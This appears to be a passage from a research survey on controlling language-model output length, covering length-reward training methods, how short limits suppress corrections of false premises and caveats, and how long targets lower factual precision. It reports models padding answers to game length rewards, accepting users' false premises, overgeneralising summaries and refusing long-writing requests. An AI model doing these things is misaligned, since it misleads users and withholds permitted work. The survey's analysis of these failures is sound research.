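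The penalty for going over the limit is small. A correct answer of 3,500 tokens still scores 0.35. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this soft penalty so that a correct answer slightly over the limit would still score higher than a wrong one. All wrong answers score zero, whatever their length, so the model learns nothing about length from problems it never solves.

The maximum-limit version matched the model trained without length targets and often used far fewer tokens than the exact-target version. Much of the difference in length between the two versions appears to have been padding. On MATH, a benchmark of mostly easier competition problems, Liu and colleagues report that the original model averaged 3,019 tokens and solved 85.9% of the problems. The exact-target version averaged 3,734 tokens and solved 82.6%, while the maximum-limit version averaged 1,912 tokens and solved 83.5%.

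*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines countdown markers like Hansel's with a reward that penalises overruns 16 times as heavily as shortfalls of the same size. Correctness accounts for 0.7 of the maximum reward of 1, and length for only 0.15. The model still gets a slightly higher reward for filling the budget. Stretching a correct 300-token answer to 3,000 tokens would add 0.12 to the reward, compared with 0.81 under L1's exact-target formula.

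### A hard cut-off during training

A simpler approach keeps the correctness reward unchanged and cuts off the model's output at a limit. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states the limit L in the prompt and discards everything after the first L tokens. The reward is 1 if the remaining text contains a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

This table compares the three rewards for a request of 3,000 tokens, again with α at 0.0003:

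| Answer | Exact target | Maximum limit | Hard cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Correct, 3,500 tokens | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hard cut-off doesn't reward padding a response, or shortening one that is already safely under the limit. But a response that would have reached the correct answer one token after the cut-off scores the same as a wrong one.

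Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The average answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 shrank from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. Imposing the 2,000-token limit from the start worked less well, with answers averaging 4,650 tokens and accuracy at 56.9%. The larger QwQ-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, lost about three percentage points of accuracy when its answers shrank by half.

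Without the cut-off, the trained models often ran far past the limit. The DeepSeek model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME problems after training with a limit of 2,000. Hou and colleagues took this as a sign that it could still think at length when needed. The overruns may instead come from the reward formula. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem run past the limit, they all score zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, including how to be brief.

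The method has done worse on newer models. When Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to two Qwen3.5 models in *HMPO*, accuracy on AIME problems fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. The models' answers naturally averaged 17,000 to 23,000 tokens across five benchmarks, so almost all of them hit the original limits of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The drop was also hard to catch in time because Hou and colleagues' procedure checks accuracy only every 20 steps.

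The drop in accuracy from training with a length cut-off may be due more to the optimisation method than to the cut-off itself. *DLER* (2025) kept the cut-off but changed the optimisation, for example by leaving out problems that gave an unbalanced training signal. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model regained the accuracy on AIME that it had lost under a plainer version of the training.

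### Shorter than the other answers

A fixed number of tokens is generous for an easy problem and tight for a hard one. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compared each answer with the model's other correct answers to the same problem instead:

r = C · (1 − α · σ((n − m) / s))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers, σ is the S-shaped function from the DPO formula, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the penalty.

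With α = 0.2, three correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens score about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Correct answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens to a harder problem get the same scores. A correct answer never scores below 0.8, and a wrong one scores 0.

The savings were larger on easier problems. Setting α to 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and by 22% on AIME, compared with the same training at α = 0. At α = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2,800 tokens instead of 4,000 on MATH and lost 1% of its accuracy.

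This reward has no requested length, so a user can't ask for 500 tokens. It also favors shorter correct answers over longer ones, however brief the model becomes.

Arora and Zanette also found that the division in GRPO can make α meaningless. Suppose all the answers to a problem are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest answer has the advantage

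(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

whatever the value of α. A penalty meant to be gentle therefore pushes as hard as a severe one on every problem the model always solves. When they tried it, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left the division out. *LEAD* (2026) likewise objects to adding the correctness and length rewards together before normalising them. In standard GRPO, the same cancellation occurs with L1's exact-target reward whenever a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, so α = 0.0003 sets the price of a token only in groups that contain both.

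Some of the shortening does not come from the length reward. Arora and Zanette's models wrote shorter answers on MATH and AIME even with the length penalty off (α = 0). Liu and colleagues trained two models with plain GRPO and no length reward, and the models' answers became 33% and 51% shorter. That training did cap answers at about 4,000 tokens, which works much like a hard cut-off. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) concludes that it is unclear how much of the compression in such studies comes from the explicit length rewards. Anyone who compares a model only before and after training will probably overstate the effect of those rewards.

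### Budgets that adapt

Newer designs adjust the length pressure during training. Liu and colleagues' own method, LACONIC, sets a budget B for the average answer and subtracts a penalty only from answers that exceed it:

r = C − λ · max((n − B)/B, 0)

After each batch, the software raises the penalty weight λ if the average length was above the budget B and lowers it if the average was below. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ at 0.5, a correct answer scores 1 at either 300 or 2,000 tokens and 0.75 at 3,000. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, adjusts its penalty on the same principle.

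LACONIC removes the incentives to pad answers and to keep shortening those that already fit the budget. Because the budget applies to the average length, short answers to easy problems can bring the penalty weight λ down to zero, and then long answers to hard problems are not penalized. While λ is above zero, however, training still rewards giving up early on problems the model rarely solves. For example, a failed attempt of 4,000 tokens can score −0.5, while one of 2,000 scores 0. Liu and colleagues cap λ to keep the penalty from overwhelming correctness. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum answer length of 4,000, the cap is 1, and at that value a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores no better than a short wrong one.

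LACONIC cut DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview's answers from an average of 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while the model's average accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. Accuracy changed more on individual benchmarks, falling by four points on AIME and three on OlympiadBench but rising by four on Minerva. As with ThinkPrune, the length budget is fixed in training, so users can't each choose a length.

Reward designs differ in how they treat the length of wrong answers. In *ERR+* (2026), a wrong answer can lose points for being longer than the others in its group but can't gain any for being shorter. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training is more stable when the length penalty applies only to correct answers. In *SelfBudgeter*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) reward wrong answers for being longer, hoping that more reasoning will lead to the solution.

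In SelfBudgeter, the model outputs a token budget before solving the problem, or a user supplies one. During training, the model is penalized if it predicts a budget larger than the number of tokens the original model needed for a correct answer. If the actual length differs from the budget by more than a set tolerance, a correct answer gets the lowest reward a correct answer can get, and likewise for a wrong one. Suppose the budget is 1,000 tokens and the tolerance is 40%. A correct answer then scores best at 600 tokens and a wrong one at 1,400.

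Letting the model announce its own budget largely removes the problem with L1's exact targets, which were drawn at random regardless of the problem's difficulty. A model that predicts it will need 300 tokens can announce a budget near 300. But if it announces 1,000 and reaches the solution after 300, it gets a higher reward for continuing to 600 than for stopping.

This training shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output on GSM8K from 2,865 tokens to 1,232 and raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 84.1%. On the 2025 AIME, its output fell from 14,444 tokens to 4,288 and its accuracy from 22.2% to 21.1%, a difference of one correct answer in 90 attempts. The same model trained with L1's maximum-limit reward used 5,214 tokens on the AIME and scored 17.9%. On GSM8K, it used 572 tokens and scored 79.6%, so its output was shorter but less accurate than with this training.

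Zheng and colleagues' method, HMPO, needs no announced budget and no number chosen in advance. The budget b for each problem is the median length of the model's correct answers to it, out of ten attempts. A correct answer shorter than b scores

r = min(1, cos(πn / 2b) + 0.8)

and every other answer scores zero. If the correct answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, the median is 3,000. The two shortest answers score 1, and the other three score the same as wrong answers.

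The budget adapts to each problem and keeps falling as the model's answers get shorter. A short answer earns no extra reward if it is wrong. A fixed budget of 12,000 tokens cut the length of Qwen3.5-9B's answers by only 12%, because many were already within that limit. The median budget cut it by 46%, from 23,065 tokens to 12,447, while average accuracy on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks stayed at 82.8%. It cut the length of a 122-billion-parameter model's answers by 19%, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

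However, if only one of the ten attempts is correct, its own length is the median, so it isn't shorter than b and scores zero. The model then learns nothing from its one solution to a hard problem.

The budget also never stops falling. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 85.2% before training and 84.6% after 16 steps, but it dropped sharply after step 20 as the model began to leave out necessary reasoning. Zheng and colleagues avoid this drop by checking accuracy every four steps and stopping early. They no longer have to choose a number of tokens, but they still have to decide how much shortening is enough.

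## What short limits remove

Someone who is trying to learn nicer handwriting asks a model for help, in 20 words or less. The model replies, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote this after LIFT, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* prints it as a sample. (The paper counts 12 words, apparently because its software splits "I'd" in two.)

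With a limit of 40 words, the same model advised practising regularly, paying attention to posture and grip, and using guidelines or a light box. All of that would have fitted under the 20-word limit, since "Practise regularly, watch your posture and grip, and use guidelines or a light box" is 14 words. But the answer under that limit contained only an offer of help, which also appeared in every other sample, including the 456-word answer written without a limit. The answer under the 80-word limit added advice on pens and paper but didn't mention guidelines or a light box. With only one sample at each limit, some of these differences may be chance.

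A user can see at once that the 12-word reply is empty, but will find it much harder to notice a missing correction or caveat in an answer that otherwise reads well.

### False premises

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking for a brief answer makes models more likely to accept a false premise. They turned stories from satirical websites such as The Onion and Le Gorafi, and joking or misleading forum posts, into serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the two governments.

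Each of 17 models gave about 430 answers under neutral instructions and about 446 under instructions to be brief. The instructions to be brief asked for an answer "in a concise manner", "in a few words", "briefly" or "in a short manner", without setting a word count. Three AI judges voted on whether each answer presented the story as fact.

Asking for brevity lowered resistance to false premises by up to 20%, and the difference was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models. These included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and all three Claude models tested. The difference was not significant for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max or the older of two DeepSeek V3 versions. With groups of this size, the test could easily miss a five-point drop, so brevity may have a small effect on these six models too.

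Some models that resisted pressure from users were still affected by brevity. In a separate test with pseudoscience and urban legends, ten models rejected significantly fewer false claims when the user sounded confident. The three Claude models were not among the ten, but brevity affected all of them. The user's confidence affected GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max, but brevity did not.

All 17 are older models that do not produce written reasoning. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) extended the benchmark to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated outright, but they had no statistical advantage when the question assumed something false. Berenstein does not report a new comparison of brief and neutral instructions.

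### Do corrections need more room?

Matteo Dora, who helped to develop the benchmark, argues in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025) that brevity has this effect because a good rebuttal generally takes a longer explanation than a short answer allows. There is some evidence that corrections are longer. In *PHRBench* (2026), four models used about 30 more words of reasoning, on average, when they corrected a false premise than when they accepted it. If a model's corrections are usually long, its short answers will contain few of them, just as the hedged answers disappeared in the toy example about spoken agreements.

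But a correct answer could pass the test without an explanation. The judges were told to accept any answer that said the event never happened or that the model was unaware of it. The models didn't give a correct answer even though they had room for one, such as "I'm not aware of any such plan," which at seven words is shorter than almost any invented story.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested newer models and varied the limit itself. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests that each contained a factual error, and reviewed every one by hand. One asks for the key features of the Tesla Model S when it launched in 2008, although customers first received the car in 2012. An AI judge that had a description of the error sorted the answers into four groups: those that openly corrected it, those that silently avoided it, those that accepted it with a hedge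 and those that accepted it flatly. This table gives the percentages of answers that accepted the error, with and without a length limit in the request:

| Model | Flat, no limit | Flat, with limit | Hedged, no limit | Hedged, with limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
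| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3 | 24.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The limit had almost no effect on Claude and Qwen, so a model that has to be brief doesn't inevitably drop corrections. In the other four models, the share of answers that accepted the error without hedging rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, while the share that accepted it with a hedge fell. Gemini's total acceptance rate rose from 10% to 21%, so the limit reduced the number of corrections and removed hedges from answers that accepted the error.

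A general request for brevity raised flat acceptance by 2 points on average, compared with 9 for a length limit. The large effect of "briefly" in the earlier benchmark therefore seems less typical of newer models, though the questions also differ.

If lack of space were the main cause, a looser limit should bring the corrections back. Chen and colleagues tried limits from 50 to 3,000 words with four of the models. Every request in this test also discouraged extra commentary, which suppresses corrections by itself. These are the percentages of answers that flatly accepted the error:

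| Model | 50 words | 200 words | 500 words | 1,000 words | 3,000 words | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.3 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.3 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.0 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 25.7 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 42.3 | 29.7 |

Raising the limit from 50 words to 500 made little difference to how often the models accepted errors. At 3,000 words, GPT-5.1 accepted them at the same rate as with no limit, and Grok's rate had moved partway back to its no-limit level, but Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more errors than at 50 words. Lack of space can't explain that increase. Some corrections also take no extra space, such as writing 2012 instead of 2008.

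For Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Grok, giving a word count at all seems to matter more than how low it is. A word count may make the prompt look like a request for a finished piece of text, which the model then writes without questioning the request. This fits the paper's broader finding that ordinary task instructions suppress corrections. When Chen and colleagues combined the length limit with a background story, a format, a style and an instruction to stick to the task, flat acceptance rose by 33 points on average, far more than with the limit alone.

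### A study in which brevity raised accuracy

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that large models often do better when they have to be brief. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion.

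Three small and four large models then answered these 115 problems again under length limits: under 50 words for mathematics, ten words for reading comprehension, and a letter with one sentence of explanation for multiple choice. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concludes that large models elaborate too much and make errors in the process.

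The choice of problems makes the gain hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with any ordinary prompt, but rewording the prompt changes which ones it gets wrong. Its accuracy on the problems it got wrong with prompt A is 0% with prompt A, by construction, and about 80% with prompt B, even though B is no better, an effect called regression to the mean. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any new prompt would probably have raised the large models' scores. For the same reason, it would probably have lowered the small models' scores a little, as the brief prompts did.

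Regression to the mean could in principle account for the whole gain, because 66.5% is still below the 78.7% that large models scored on problems where they did better than small ones. To separate regression from the effect of brevity, Hakim would have needed to compare the brief prompts with a reworded ordinary prompt, or test them on all 1,485 problems. Without the second test, nobody knows how many of the other 1,370 problems the large models would get wrong under a limit. Hakim does acknowledge that the reported narrowing of the gap is an upper bound, because the large models in the experiment trailed the small ones by 44 points, compared with 28 in the full set of models.

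The brief prompts changed the answer format as well as the length. For multiple-choice problems, the original prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief one told the model to reply with a letter. Hakim's software searched for a letter and marked the answer wrong if it found none, so some of the gain may come from answers that were easier for the software to read. In a manual check of 200 answers, the software had read 98.5% correctly. At that rate, it would have misread about 690 of the study's 46,035 answers, and many of those could be in a set of problems chosen for low scores.

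On BoolQ, the reading-comprehension benchmark, the brief prompt did not narrow the gap between small and large models, which went from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim suggests that models need to elaborate when they combine information from several sentences. A simpler explanation is that the "brief" prompt, if anything, asked for a longer answer. The original prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief one asked for yes or no with a reason, in up to ten words.

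A third set of prompts asked for the final answer with no reasoning or explanation at all. The large models scored 61.7% with these, about 5 points less than with the brief prompts, and the small models scored about 12 points less. This comparison is more reliable than the headline result, because Hakim did not use either set of prompts to choose the problems. It suggests that removing the intermediate steps altogether costs accuracy, at least on these problems. (What happens to written reasoning when training shortens it is a separate question.)

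Even if the full 26 points were real, they would not contradict the results on false premises. Each of these problems has a correct answer that fits in a word or a number, so a model loses no marks for leaving out everything else. But a user with a mistaken belief needs to hear about the mistake.

### Caveats in summaries

Summaries make it easier to see what a limit removes, because they can be compared with the original text. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models condense the management discussions in 300 quarterly filings by large American companies. The summaries were limited to a fixed number of bullet points and came to about 4% of the original length. The researchers then split the texts into individual facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context, which includes the caveats, comparisons and offsetting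 factors that a reader needs to interpret a result, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% in the summaries.

To test whether the missing context mattered, the researchers had two other models judge whether each text was good, bad or neutral news for investors. Their verdict on GPT-5.4 mini's summary differed from their verdict on the full filing in 31.5% of cases. When the models read the full filing a second time, their verdict changed in 7.0% of cases. The researchers then added the missing context to the summaries that had changed the verdict. This restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Missing context therefore explains some, but not most, of the changed verdicts.

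The length limit caused only part of the damage. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 mini to keep the comparison, caveat or qualifier that makes each point interpretable, the share of changed verdicts on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2% with the same number of bullet points. That removed about two fifths of the excess over the rate for simple rereading. For transcripts of earnings calls, the share fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. The transcripts were shorter than the filings, so more of their context had survived without the instruction.

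Counting hedging words can be a misleading way to measure such losses. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with summaries of them. The summaries had fewer hedges overall because they left out much of the hesitation of ordinary speech, but formal hedges became more frequent. Counting only formal hedges would have made the summaries seem more cautious than the videos.

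### Overgeneralised findings

A summary can also make a finding sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three such changes: turning a result about particular patients into a statement about patients in general, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

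ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with short ones by experts from the journal service NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

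Lack of space doesn't explain these omissions well. One trial found that dulaglutide, at certain weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract reports this in 43 words, which also cover the patients' other medication and the lack of an effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B reduced it to 18 words, calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omits the placebo and the 26 weeks but adds a claim about safety that the abstract's conclusion doesn't make. A 17-word sentence could have kept both details: "In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide improved glycaemic control more than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes."

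Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives a simpler example, in which "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective". The three words saved all come from omitting "in this study", not from changing "was" to "is". Peters and Chin-Yee also found that telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim.

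Peters and Chin-Yee varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (how random the model's word choices are) but not the summary length, and Lee and colleagues kept their limit fixed. A direct test would be to request summaries of the same article in, say, 50, 100 and 200 words and count the broadened claims and missing caveats at each length. No such test appears to have been published, so nobody has shown that overgeneralisation gets worse as the limit gets tighter.

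### What to count before and after imposing a limit

A developer who plans to impose a limit can look for these losses by collecting several answers to each prompt with and without it. The prompts should be typical of what users ask, not ones on which the model did badly. A reworded prompt with no limit is a useful third condition, because it shows how much the answers change from rewording alone. In each set of answers, count:

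- Words. On one test in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded its limit in 49% of answers.
- Answers that contain something the user can act on. The 12-word reply about handwriting does not.
- Corrected premises, using requests with known errors. The four groups that Chen and colleagues used separate an open correction from a silent one, and hedged acceptance from flat acceptance.
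- Refusals, separately from corrections. The test of pseudoscience by Le Jeune and colleagues counts a refusal as a correct answer, so a model could do well on it by refusing everything.
- Caveats that would change what the reader does. List them from the answers without a limit, then look for each one by meaning, since a count of words such as "may" can rise while the important caveats disappear.
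- Details that restrict a finding, such as who took part, the dose, the comparison and the duration.
- Intermediate steps and named sources, if users need them to check the answer.
- Claims, both in total and per sentence. If the limit halves the number of claims and the number of caveats, the remaining claims are about as well qualified as before. If the caveats fall faster, as in the summaries that Lee and colleagues studied, the answer has become more one-sided as well as shorter. More claims per sentence may mean that the model has kept its facts and dropped the explanations.

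## What long targets add

A model that has to write 500 words may use up its high-confidence facts before it reaches that length. To fill the remaining space, it can add lower-confidence facts, restate earlier points, or include lists, background, and generic remarks or advice.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths. The 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru gives the district where he was born and dates his appointment as Chief Justice of Andhra Pradesh to February 2010. The 200-word version opens with only the region of his birth, wrongly dates the appointment to 2009, and adds that his fairness earned him the respect of his peers.

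### Factual precision from 100 to 500 words

The study covered 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Boston Tea Party. For each one, Zhao and colleagues requested texts of around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words and changed nothing else in the prompt. Their software split each text into single facts. It looked for support for each fact on a Wikipedia page and, if it found none, in the results of one Google search. Factual precision is the share of facts it found support for.

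In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The software agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of a sample of 786 facts, so its error rate is larger than the effect it measured. Random mistakes would not create a decline, though they would make a real one harder to detect. But a single web search is more likely to miss a true fact if it is obscure, and longer biographies probably contain more such facts, so checking errors may account for some of the decline.

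### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, all on biographies. One is that errors spread. For example, a model that gets a birthplace wrong might then invent a local school. They marked each fact as supported or unsupported and measured the correlation between facts one place apart, two places apart and so on. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and practically zero for facts further apart.

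They also falsified a detail in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. The precision of the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography was 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% after the true sentence. In one case, the false sentence placed the Cleveland broadcaster Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati, and GPT-4o then described his show on a Cleveland station. This is a fairly mild test, since few later facts depend on a detail like that.

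Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) found some evidence on the other side in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They put five related questions in one prompt and gave it to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth, and from 45% to 24% after three mistakes in a row. However, half the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages, and a model that can't answer questions about a topic will make several mistakes in a row even if none causes the next. Zhao and colleagues removed this effect by measuring errors relative to each biography's error rate. The five questions also determined which facts the models had to give, whereas a model writing a biography can give the facts it has the highest confidence in.

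The length of the text a model has already written doesn't explain the drop in accuracy between 100 and 500 words. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words about the person's career. The career section was 92.5% correct after 100 words on early life and 92.3% correct after about 400. Accuracy also didn't decline when the first topic was the person's personal life. Context length could still matter in texts of several thousand words.

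The last explanation is that the model runs out of reliable facts. To test this, Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two, pooling pairs of prompts so that both versions covered the same topics in the same number of words. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%.

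All these answers were about equally long, so errors had similar room to spread and the amount of earlier text was similar. They differed in how much the model had to say about each topic. In 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o calls Southern California a "vibrant and culturally rich environment". In 200 words, it mentions that he grew up there but doesn't describe the region.

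The third explanation is the best supported because halving the words per topic raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, while planted errors and longer contexts changed it by about half a point at most. But it doesn't account for every error. GPT-4o gave the right date for Kakru's appointment at 100 words and a wrong one at 200, so that error didn't come from running out of knowledge. The tests of the second and third explanations used only GPT-4o.

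If running out of facts is the main problem, giving the model source material should help. *LongWeave* (2025) is consistent with this. Its long writing tasks include news articles and sales reports based on supplied material, and it counted 156 cases of incomplete factual coverage but only 27 of fabricated facts.

### What precision leaves out

A longer text with lower precision can contain many more true facts. Suppose the biographies have 15 facts per 100 words (an invented figure). At 94.5% precision, a 100-word biography contains 14.2 supported facts and 0.8 unsupported ones. At 90.5% precision, a 500-word biography contains 67.9 supported facts and 7.1 unsupported ones. The extra 400 words add about 54 supported facts and 6 unsupported ones, so 89.5% of the added facts are supported. If the longer text contains more filler, it gains fewer facts of both kinds.

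Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the reader wants to know. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this explicit with a score called F1@K, where K is the number of true facts the reader wants. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and

F1@K = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The 500-word biography scores 0.95 whether the reader wants 10 facts or 60, while the 100-word one scores 0.97 for 10 facts and 0.38 for 60.

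The extra facts may also be unimportant. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) checked answers against a list of facts that a good answer should include. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims per answer and covered 42.6% of the listed facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims but covered only 44.4%, and its precision was 10 points lower. This compares two models rather than two requested lengths, so a single model asked for a longer answer might add more of the listed facts.

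### How models miss long targets

At 500 words, GPT-4o can usually write about as much as the prompt requests. At several thousand words, many models from 2024 and 2025 could not. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 26 of them in *LIFEBench* (2025), using 360 tasks in English and Chinese and ten requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. These are the approximate average lengths for English tasks with an exact target, calculated from the percentage deviations they report:

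| Model | 1,024 words requested | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 900 |
| o3-mini | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,300 | 1,600 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 900 | 1,600 | 2,600 | 4,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,500 | 2,800 | 4,800 | 6,800 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,000 words whether the prompt asked for 1,024 or 8,192. GPT-4o's output limit doesn't explain its short responses, since it allowed up to 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words.

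OpenAI's o3-mini kept close to its targets up to 4,096 words. At 8,192, it refused or wrote only part of the text in nearly half of cases, mostly refusing outright. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of safety training, since the model could evidently write long texts. But their experiments on a base model, which has had no fine-tuning, indicate that such refusals also arise from the first phase of training, on ordinary text.

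They also had GPT-4o judge the quality of the texts and told it to ignore length. GPT-4o's own texts scored 9.7 out of 10 for accuracy at both 1,024 and 8,192 requested words. From results like this, the study concludes that following a length request generally doesn't harm quality. But GPT-4o did not follow the longer request, so both scores were for texts of about 1,000 words. The texts that did run past 8,192 words came from several open models. They scored low, and many consisted of meaningless repetition.

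*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much length varies when the same request is run five times. The request was for 100 sections, and the reported accuracy scores imply a target of 20,000 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 176 words with a standard deviation of only 3, GPT-4o mini averaged 959, and LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long texts, averaged 6,320 with a standard deviation of 2,866. He and colleagues use the term "pseudo-stability" for models that are consistent only because they always stop far too soon.

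Some of the failed texts stopped early, for example after 10 of 40 sections, with a polite line expressing hope that the sections were helpful. Others jumped from an early section to the last one or fell into a loop. He and colleagues also tracked the models' attention to the instructions during writing. In one small Qwen model, attention rose at the start of each new section until about 1,500 tokens, then collapsed, and the model began to repeat itself. They treat this as a correlation rather than proof of a cause.

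Some models that stop early can write much more when software keeps them from ending. Software by He and colleagues blocks the end-of-text token until the last section. Once a section is long enough, it also makes the next heading more likely, preferably at the end of a sentence. With this software, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average output rose from 445 words to 15,651, and an AI judge's score for its creative writing stayed at 86.7%. That score does not measure how much of the added text was new.

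Newer models can write much longer texts. In *Lost in Stories* (2026), about 91% of the stories by GPT-5 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were longer than 6,000 words. Some models still miss even moderate length targets. When *DRBench Pro* (2026) asked seven models for research reports of 1,200 words, MiniMax and GLM tended to write too much and Gemma too little.

### Repetition and padding

LongWriter-Zero-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long texts, showed the most extreme repetition in recent measurements. According to *POLARIS* (2026), 58% of the non-empty lines in a typical story were exact copies of earlier ones, and the repetition got worse as the stories got longer. Rewards for hitting an exact length can encourage this kind of filler.

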